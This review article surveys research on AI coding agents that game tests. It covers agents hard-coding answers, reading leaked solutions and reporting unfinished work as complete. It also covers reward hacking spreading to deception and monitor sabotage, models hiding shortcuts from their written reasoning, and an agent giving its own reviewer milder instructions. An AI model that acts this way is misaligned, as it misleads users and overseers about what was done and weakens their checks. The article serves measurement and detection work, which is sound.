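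That protection weakened when the tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made versions with the same opportunities for gaming, but in which an honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models gamed these versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase could be due to chance.

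Gaming also rose sharply when Thaman linked five tasks in a row, then levelled off with six or seven. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent could not check, because the grader used data or limits hidden from it. The difficulty of checking the work probably mattered, since the rate should have kept rising if gaming increased only because longer jobs gave agents more chances to do it.

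### The case for a drive to appear successful

Greenblatt proposed the idea of apparent-success-seeking in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He based it mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often stopped early, skipped parts of the job and described the result as complete.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous work so that users could interrupt it. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interruption feature or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the agent described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, the agent acknowledged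 that it had not.

The errors usually made the work look better than it was, which suggests a common cause, since ordinary mistakes should sometimes make good work look bad. According to Greenblatt, agents tended to skip difficult parts when the omission was hard to see, and almost never said they were unsure of their work. He also saw agents overlook a serious flaw while presenting their work but identify it immediately when asked about problems.

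Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training, which can reward an agent for leaving out a part that might visibly fail without saying so. He thinks the behaviour comes from "subconscious" drives and rules of thumb, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than from a coherent goal or intentional sabotage. He concedes that many of his examples could reflect a lack of skill.

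His evidence comes mostly from one person's use of two models on tasks near the limits of their ability, often with little supervision. He expects fewer such problems in ordinary, closely supervised software work. This difference may explain why the Transluce study found severe overselling in so few sessions.

Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that by April 2027 this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear by then. Both forecasts concern tasks as difficult for future models as his were for Opus. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's scenarios, which is encouraging, but those scenarios do not reproduce the work that Greenblatt described.

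### Reflexes or the pursuit of a goal?

The behaviours Greenblatt describes may be better understood as habits that scored well in training and persist where they no longer help, rather than as attempts to win the user's approval. An agent seeking approval should change its behaviour when it learns what the user wants. Greenblatt told his agents to work thoroughly and resist stopping early, but they often stopped early anyway.

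Training can create habits that serve no goal. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which happened to give higher scores to text about them. The models kept mentioning them, although this didn't help users. An agent's habit of ending every job with a confident list of achievements could have a similar origin.

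Greenblatt's view is close to this, since he thinks a mixture of motives that worked in training drives most of the behaviour. The disagreement matters for predicting how agents will behave in new situations, because a reflex should stay much the same when the grader changes, while an agent pursuing a good grade should find new ways to get one.

Some agents adapt in ways that no single fixed habit explains. In one run that Gui describes, a DeepSeek agent was asked to fix a fault in Linux. It reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a project as it stood before the fix, and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. Each time a search failed, the agent looked somewhere else, and it eventually worked out its own plan.

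Gui calls such searching a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments that leaked their answers. Many models searched in similar ways, even where there was no answer to find, which supports this explanation. But Gui did not examine the models' training, and an agent that doesn't know the answer is missing has a reason to look for it. Gui found no clear attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to search for answers, although that model had often retrieved existing fixes in Cursor's audit. Gui's problems were unseen and the agents could only read the code, so whatever Opus learned, its behavior seems to depend on the circumstances.

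OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research tested this question more directly, in work Rogero also describes. They trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grader preferred, then observed what it did when these preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and did so more as its original training progressed. A fixed reflex should not depend on what the model believes about the grader, so this is good evidence that o3 pursued the grader's approval in some situations. It does not show that newer models do so in everyday work.

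*Truthgate* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that agents cheat in a more calculating way. It gave three Claude 5.5 models programming puzzles with impossible tests and offered them a channel described as unrecorded. An agent that wanted to avoid getting caught should have preferred to cheat through this channel, but the models did not. They admitted every cheat when asked, though they almost never volunteered one. Other models may behave differently, since most of those UK AISI tested denied having cheated.

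### What happens when the reward changes

If rewards cause gaming, changing them should change how often agents do it. The Qwen Team tested this by adding a monitor to a model's training. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, web access and edits for shortcuts, such as retrieving the original fix, and penalized any it found, so passing the tests was no longer enough for full reward. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

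The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The total is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Result | Trained without the monitor (%) | Trained with the monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Took a flagged shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76 | 1.31 |

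This experiment is stronger evidence for the training explanation than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the reward. When the model trained without the monitor, passes with no flagged shortcuts fell sharply late in training, even when the overall pass rate stayed high. The model that relied more on shortcuts had the higher overall pass rate, so a buyer comparing only those rates would have chosen it. The results are also evidence against the idea that the model gamed tasks only because it couldn't solve them honestly, although training with the monitor may have improved its ability to do so.

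The monitor used to shape the model's behaviour was also used to judge which passes were free of shortcuts. Any shortcut it missed would count as honest work, so gaming may have fallen by less than measured. Rogero notes the related danger that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide the shortcut and still take it. The Qwen monitor examined actions instead, which are harder to disguise than stated intentions.

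Rewarding appearance had a similar effect. When an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge instead operated the page and scored what happened, code length stayed stable and the model did better on separate test tasks. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that poor grading teaches models to make their work look good.

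### What happens when training permits the shortcut

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to game tests in production coding environments. According to Rogero, learning to game tests drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

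The researchers then told models during training that gaming the tests was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still gamed the tests but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming puzzles with incorrect tests and told it about the available shortcuts. In the runs where it learned to game, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training. They then put the model in unrelated scenarios, such as one where it could expand its own role at a trading firm by falsely implicating a colleague. Its misbehaviour in these scenarios rose as it learned to game, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

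Adding an instruction that gaming was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting, kept the misbehaviour close to the level of models that had never learned to game. However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit, so the technique may not work for every model.

The tests rewarded the same shortcuts with and without permission, but the models behaved differently afterwards. The effect of a reward therefore also depends on how training presents the rewarded behaviour. This may be because a model that games the tests with permission is following instructions, while one that does so without permission learns to disregard them. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works.

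Teaching a model in advance that gaming was acceptable did not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented gaming as compatible with good behaviour. Its statements about gaming became more favourable, but once it learned to game, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's statements about gaming therefore do not reliably predict what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

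Giving a model permission to game during training can also teach it to game mainly when it has that permission. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models gamed almost every task when their training instructions included a sentence encouraging it. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the gaming almost disappeared.

These experiments show that gaming can remain a narrow habit or become part of a wider change in behaviour. Training on coding tests could therefore plausibly produce a general drive to appear successful. But framing a colleague is very different from overselling a repair, and neither experiment shows that the behaviour Greenblatt observed arose this way.

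### What agents know and what users leave out

In most cases where an agent games a test that contradicts the specification, it has noticed the conflict, so a lack of awareness does not explain the behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on such tests. In 97 percent of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognised the conflict. In 34 percent, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. In 35 percent, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

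An agent's awareness of a problem matters more when the problem is less visible. In the SecureVibe experiments, the less secure model was also less likely to plan for the hidden risk. An agent that restarts a service without finding the cause of a fault may likewise believe that the repair is sound. The 97 percent figure applies only to tasks in which the contradiction was visible, so it is weak evidence about these cases.

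The Qwen Team argues that requests will always leave something out, because people often can't state everything they expect until a bad result shows them what they omitted. In the sales example, the manager might not think about the age of the figures until they turned out to be old. Hoang's chess experiment supports this explanation, since the agent stopped using the chess program once the instructions defined "your own ability".

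*Truthgate* also found that adding a one-sentence notice reduced Claude Sonnet's cheating by 64 to 95 percent, depending on which of four notices was used, with no measurable drop in honest passes. This doesn't show that the original request was unclear, because the study presents the notices as deterrents, and a deterrent can work even if the agent already knows what the user wants. In Matter's experiments with missing packages, some agents quoted an explicit rule and then broke it, which an unclear request cannot explain.

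Everyday complaints point more towards lack of skill and misunderstanding. The Qwen Team used a language model to label about 536,000 exchanges between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Of the users' negative reactions, 56.6 percent were about errors in carrying out the work and 21.1 percent were about misunderstandings. These categories could include some gaming, and users could complain only about problems they noticed.

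The experiments can rule out ignorance as the cause of gaming in many impossible tasks, and they show that rewards affect how often models game. They do not show whether models learn a collection of shortcuts or a general drive to appear successful, because training could produce either and both would lead to more gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that they had no access to the leading models' training environments. Without that access, outside researchers cannot check whether an agent is repeating a shortcut that training rewarded or has found a new one to get the same result.

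## Which automated checks reveal it?

Outsiders rarely know how a developer trained a model, so they must look for gaming in what the agent leaves behind. Suppose a shop gives an agent ten tests and asks it to write a function that calculates postage. The agent could hard-code the ten expected prices, change the tests, or copy a finished function from elsewhere on the machine. These methods leave different traces, and no single automated check detects all three.

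| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The code fails in cases the agent did not see | Whether the cause was gaming or a bug, and whether a correct answer was copied |
| Record of edits to test files | The agent changed a test | Whether it was repairing, tidying or weakening the test |
| Model judge reading the code | The code contains stored answers or similar special cases | How the agent arrived at code that looks normal |
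| Planted shortcut | The agent took that shortcut | Whether it took any other |
| Written reasoning | What the agent wrote about its plan | Anything it did without writing about it |

### Three checks on the same programs

*EvilGenie* compared the first three kinds of evidence directly. Its 154 tasks are hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the set of programming puzzles that *ImpossibleBench* also used. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, some of the tests and a script to run them. The agent could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, but no more than ten.

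Researchers ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person examined each program flagged by a held-out test, a changed test file or any of five model judges, and decided whether the agent had gamed the tests. The researchers only spot-checked the other programs, so the results could omit gaming that every method missed.

The judges did best. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which contained an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. But the two agents compared, Codex and Claude Code, had hard-coded answers on only about four of these problems, so there were very few cases for the judges to catch.

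On the same 145 problems, nine programs from the three agents passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Two had stored answers. Three used a rule of thumb that worked for many inputs but not all. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test.

Three more of Claude's rules of thumb passed every test, so the held-out tests missed them. Two of its programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to programs that passed those tests would have skipped them. The held-out tests added so little because the judge had already found both cases of stored answers that they exposed. However, they take few resources to run, and *EvilGenie* suggests using them in large studies to reduce the number of programs a judge has to read.

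A check for edited test files flagged six cases, all from Gemini, but none involved a wrong program. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after its program passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had removed the script's time limit, which the researchers counted as reward hacking, but its program also passed the original script.

The definition of gaming affected the results more than the choice of judge did. Claude Code stored answers on 2.1 percent of the 145 problems and used a rule of thumb on another 20.7 percent. A judge that counts both as gaming would report 22.8 percent.

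These agents are old, and short puzzles are easy to judge. *EvilGenie* notes that judges did substantially worse on real projects in *ImpossibleBench*. It also cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on longer tasks, where a judge missed 16.7 percent of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the honest ones. METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs. With those error rates, the judge would correctly flag 15 runs and wrongly flag about 35, so about 70 percent of its flags would be wrong.

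Newer models also rarely game the *EvilGenie* benchmark, which leaves it little to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on 100 *EvilGenie* samples each, and none gamed more than 2 percent of them.

### Telling gaming from failure

A judge is most useful when a score overstates the work and the cause is unclear, as with the gap in *SpecBench*. Kezendirane (2026) tested this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with a small task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of its listed orders that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by marking orders complete without doing the work, or by dropping unfinished orders from the list. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it, reversed the suspect action and checked whether the score fell.

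A small Llama model tried to game the score in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35. The table shows how well different detectors separated the two groups.

| Detector | Gaming attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow definition of gaming | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition of gaming | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition of gaming | 9 | 1 |
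| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewording the small judge's instructions only traded false alarms for misses, while the more capable Gemini model did better on the same evidence. The rules did best, but that was almost guaranteed because they check for the same two actions that were used to define an attempt.

Kezendirane then scripted 25 runs with a kind of gaming that neither the rules nor the judges' instructions mentioned. The agent completed extra orders from outside the task, which raised its score to about 67 percent when it had done only half of the required work. Neither the rules nor Gemini flagged any of these runs, although 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders. In at least half of these judgements, Gemini had instructions to treat any action that raised the score without real progress as manipulation, but it classed the runs as unfinished work.

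When given the full record of actions, the small Llama judge flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest failures. But its explanations all gave the same false reason, that the agent had removed required orders. Someone investigating the flags would have looked for the wrong fault. These results come from one artificial task and a single script, but they are a reason to test judges on kinds of gaming that their instructions do not describe.

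Sometimes neither the code nor the transcript contains the evidence needed to detect specification gaming. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two accepted solutions to a telecom record-matching task. One agent matched the records from the data, and the other used answer labels it had found online. Both received full marks, and no test of the finished file could show which agent had matched the records itself.

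Zheng and colleagues collect evidence from the system that runs the evaluation, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. Their method gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96 percent) were correct. It wrongly flagged 3 honest agents and missed 2 that had gamed. A model that read only the task, transcript and result was right 36 percent of the time.

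That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers chose tasks that could be judged only with evidence from the running system. Also, 84 of the 144 runs were honest, so a detector that called every run honest would have scored 58 percent. A score of 36 percent suggests a poor detector as much as a poor source of evidence. The full method costs $5 to $10 per run, although its automatic part needs no model and takes less than two minutes.

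### Shortcuts planted in advance

Roth and colleagues extended the planted-shortcut method from games to practical work. They used Terminal Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They gave each task a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests, as if someone had left it there by mistake. Monitoring software logged every access to those files.

Five agents attempted all 89 tasks under each of five sets of instructions, producing 2,225 transcripts. The table shows the percentage of the 2,183 finished runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

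| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Do not exploit a possible information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not access solution or test files | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
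| Do not read this particular folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

Four of the five models took the shortcut much less often as the instructions disclosed more about it. Gemini, the exception, still accessed the files in 14 of 86 runs when the instructions named the folder and banned reading it. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a weakness they haven't found. Under that warning, every model took the shortcut in more than one run in ten.

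The first row is weaker evidence of bad conduct than the others. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log does not distinguish that run from one in which the agent concealed the copying. It also records that an agent opened a file but not whether it meant to. In one Gemini run, the agent wrote that it had read a test file by accident.

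The main limit is that the log covers only the planted files. An agent that passed by some other shortcut counts as honest, so the rates are lower bounds on gaming in these 89 tasks. They may overstate gaming in ordinary work, where the answer is seldom stored in a nearby folder.

A model's behaviour with one planted shortcut does not predict its behaviour with another. In Roth and colleagues' earlier experiments with games, GLM-5.1 read an opponent's leaked instructions in 60 percent of trials but tampered with the opponent's instructions in only 5.7 percent. Results on one benchmark do not predict results on another either. The four newer models that gamed at most 2 percent of *EvilGenie* samples gamed 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed *ImpossibleBench* least often but took the planted shortcut most often.

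Planted shortcuts may also make agents game the task earlier than they otherwise would. Under the general warning, half of the agents that opened the folder did so in the first quarter of their work. In the public benchmark runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, which had no planted shortcuts, the typical first attempt came 60 percent of the way through.

Checking whether an agent used a planted shortcut sometimes still requires a judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and had two models decide whether each higher score was a genuine improvement. The rates it reports, from 20.8 to 76.1 percent depending on the agent, therefore include the judges' mistakes.

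### What silence in the reasoning means

Reading an agent's written reasoning can settle questions that no test can. For example, the agent in the Transluce study that deleted a failing test noted the deletion in its reasoning but left it out of its summary. However, a model can also take a shortcut without writing about it, a problem that Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised.

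Training can make this worse because, as Rogero noted, penalising what a model writes can teach it to hide its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on that model. Google examined a training run that had put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

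Suppose the 26 percent rise in those features means 26 percent more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the reasoning would mention 89 and omit 11. At the end there would be 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 omitted. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a fall of about 10 percent, although the total had risen by about a quarter and the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

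In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not measure how often released models hide shortcuts.

They do show that an agent's reasoning is stronger evidence when it mentions gaming than when it doesn't. If the agent writes down a plan to store the answers just before storing them, that is hard to explain away. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't game the task, especially if training penalised admissions. If a new model's reasoning mentions half as many shortcuts as its predecessor's, the new model may game half as often, or it may have learned to write about gaming less.

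*HACKTRACE* (2026) looks for evidence in the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while generating code) rather than in what it writes. The detector learns from both successful and failed attempts at shortcuts, so it could in principle catch cases like Claude's stored answers that failed the visible tests. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

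### When the test is wrong

Stricter held-out tests, a natural response to gaming, can reject valid work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those reviewed.

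In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one request was for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The tests used a helper function by a name that was not in the request, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three bugs.

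OpenAI selected these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

Overly strict tests can also favour an agent that remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the request did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's published release notes. An honest agent that had never seen the fix would probably have failed.

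OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Many of the tests were again too strict and could reject good work, but some were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for an automated review that OpenAI ran alongside them.

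Faulty tests may encourage the gaming they are meant to detect. *EvilGenie* included nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description. The three agents gamed the task in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with 5 of 435 attempts at the others.

Strict tests are still useful. Checking a repair again after a restart, as *Incident-Arena* does, exposes failures that a quick check misses, and stricter tests of code can do the same. But failing a held-out test is evidence against the agent only if other correct solutions would pass it. Most benchmarks run the developers' own solution, which proves that the task is possible but can't reveal a test that only that solution can pass. Running a second correct program, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would often reveal such a test.

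## How well do human and AI reviewers catch it?

Besides running tests, many projects require a review before they merge a change. A reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a stored answer, a fix that only hides the symptom, or a function that will be hard to change later. The reviewer may be a maintainer or, increasingly, another AI system.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic test results with maintainers' verdicts. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human fixes from the same benchmark, all of which the projects had originally merged. Nobody told the maintainers which changes came from an AI.

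The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human fixes, so even good work often fails a second review. METR therefore measured the agents against that baseline:

adjusted merge rate = share the maintainers would merge / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50 percent, meaning they would merge its changes half as often as human changes that the projects had already accepted.

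Across five models, the adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

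For each rejection, the maintainers chose one main reason: the change did not solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only the first two show that the tests missed bad behaviour, since a change that ignores the project's style may still do what the request asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not work properly. GPT-5 had markedly more code quality problems than the Claude models.

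Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a first review, so METR does not claim that agents are unable to pass review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' continuous integration. They may have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and it disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

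The study also can't show how many defects the maintainers missed, because the merge rate went up even when a maintainer approved a change with a hidden fault.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. FrontierCode, a more recent benchmark, also measures whether agents' changes are good enough to merge, but it tests newer agents. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades changes using held-out tests and a rubric written by maintainers. No maintainer reviews each change, so the score is a prediction of whether a maintainer would merge it.

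The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which grades with tests alone, and 29.3 percent on FrontierCode, which applies a stricter standard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and 13.4 percent. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of these differences.

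### AI reviewers and patches that only look right

To measure how many defects a reviewer misses, researchers need patches they know are wrong. SWE-ABS, a strengthened set of tests for SWE-bench Verified, identifies such patches. Its developers generated extra tests from the official fixes, partly with a language model. They then inspected all 500 problems by hand and, for 53 of them, repaired tests that were too closely tied to the official fix. The stronger tests reject 19.78 percent of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents.

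Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave AI reviewers 90 such agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the original tests. After rechecking every label against written rules, the researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each at three effort settings. They could read the bug report and the project's code, run commands and write their own tests, but they could not see the scoring tests, the official fix or anything the patch's author had written about the patch. They were told to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

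The table shows the false successes (wrong patches accepted) and false alarms (correct patches rejected).

| Reviewer and effort | False successes, of 55 | False alarms, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
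| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but even the best setting accepted 45 percent of them. Shen and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance only for Opus, and the data supported two predictions about its accuracy, that high effort would have a lower rate of false success than low effort and that medium effort would be at most 15 points worse than high. Part of the problem at low effort was that Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong.

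### Seeing the defect and accepting the patch

Reviewers often noticed the problem. Shen and colleagues had language models classify what each review said. Of the 495 reviews of wrong patches across all nine settings, 257 named the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewer rejected the patch in 146 of those 257 reviews and accepted it in the other 111.

A maintainer who read only the verdicts, and not the comments, would have missed those 111 warnings. The comments may also contain many needless warnings, but the study did not count how often reviewers raised similar concerns when they accepted correct patches.

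The reviewers may also have been right to accept some of these patches. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests can check for behaviour the bug report does not require. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the bug reports with the failing tests. Of the 55 wrong patches, it judged that 32 failed tests for behaviour the report did not require, 6 failed tests for behaviour the report did require, and 14 were unclear. The other 3 had no failing test because the researchers had found their defects by reading the code. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 patches that failed tests for behaviour not required by the report, but only 1 of the 6 that failed tests for required behaviour.

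Without the 32 disputed patches, the study can no longer show for any model that high effort catches more wrong patches than low, or that medium effort is nearly as good as high, partly because only 23 wrong patches remain. Opus still accepted fewer of them at high effort (8) than at low (13), but that difference could be due to chance. One of the models under test made the judgements about the 32 disputed patches, and no person checked those judgements.

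Of the 27 false alarms (rejections of correct patches), 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. A maintainer might well have wanted to hear about those defects.

Opus may also have judged some patches by remembering the official fix. For 38 of 67 problems, it could read only the bug report and reproduce every line of the official fix that wasn't in the report. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches for these 38 problems, compared with 31 percent for problems it remembered partly. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the bugs whose fixes it remembered may be harder to review. It would have no fix to remember for private code, so its error rate there could be different.

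### What a thousand submissions would yield

Most patches that reach a reviewer are not wrong, so the error rates alone don't show how useful a reviewer would be. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests reject 16.7 percent of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at high effort accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones, so it would

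- accept 167 × 25/55, or about 76, of the wrong patches and stop the other 91
- reject 833 × 2/35, or about 48, of the correct patches and accept the other 785.

The table compares this with other settings.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Wrong patches stopped | Correct patches rejected | Correct share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 167 | 0 | 0 | 83.3% |
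| Opus 5.5, low | 112 | 55 | 48 | 87.5% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 76 | 91 | 48 | 91.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 106 | 61 | 167 | 86.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 85 | 82 | 95 | 89.7% |

Opus at high effort would stop more than half of the wrong patches for about $120, but a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Haiku at medium effort would cost about $4, but it would reject 167 correct patches along with 61 wrong ones. A developer might soon stop reading Haiku's rejections if nearly three out of four were mistaken.

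These figures are rough. With only 35 correct patches in the study, the 48 mistaken rejections could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 155. If all the disputed patches were acceptable, about 52 of the 76 acceptances counted as errors would be correct, but about 46 of the 91 wrong patches that Opus stopped would become mistaken rejections, so the total number of mistakes would hardly change.

Zax Shen, the lead author, develops Trust My Bot, an agent harness that has an AI reviewer check code before it leaves the developer's machine. The paper found that no setting is a strong safeguard, which does little to promote such a product, so the conflict of interest is less worrying than if the results had favored it.

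### Reviewers who believe the author

Shen and colleagues' reviewers never read the agent's account of its work, so persuasive summaries cannot have caused their mistakes. In everyday use, an AI reviewer often reads both the code and the agent's description of it. Greenblatt describes how this can go wrong in his essay for Redwood Research, again based on his own observations and without error rates.

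He found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that the agents had achieved something they had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Reviewers also often accepted agents' excuses for missing work, such as a time limit that did not exist. Runs in which agents cheated achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress.

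A second weakness was that when the agent under review started the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a milder review. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a learned habit of playing down problems, which fits his idea of apparent-success-seeking. An independent harness could remove this opportunity by supplying the reviewer's instructions.

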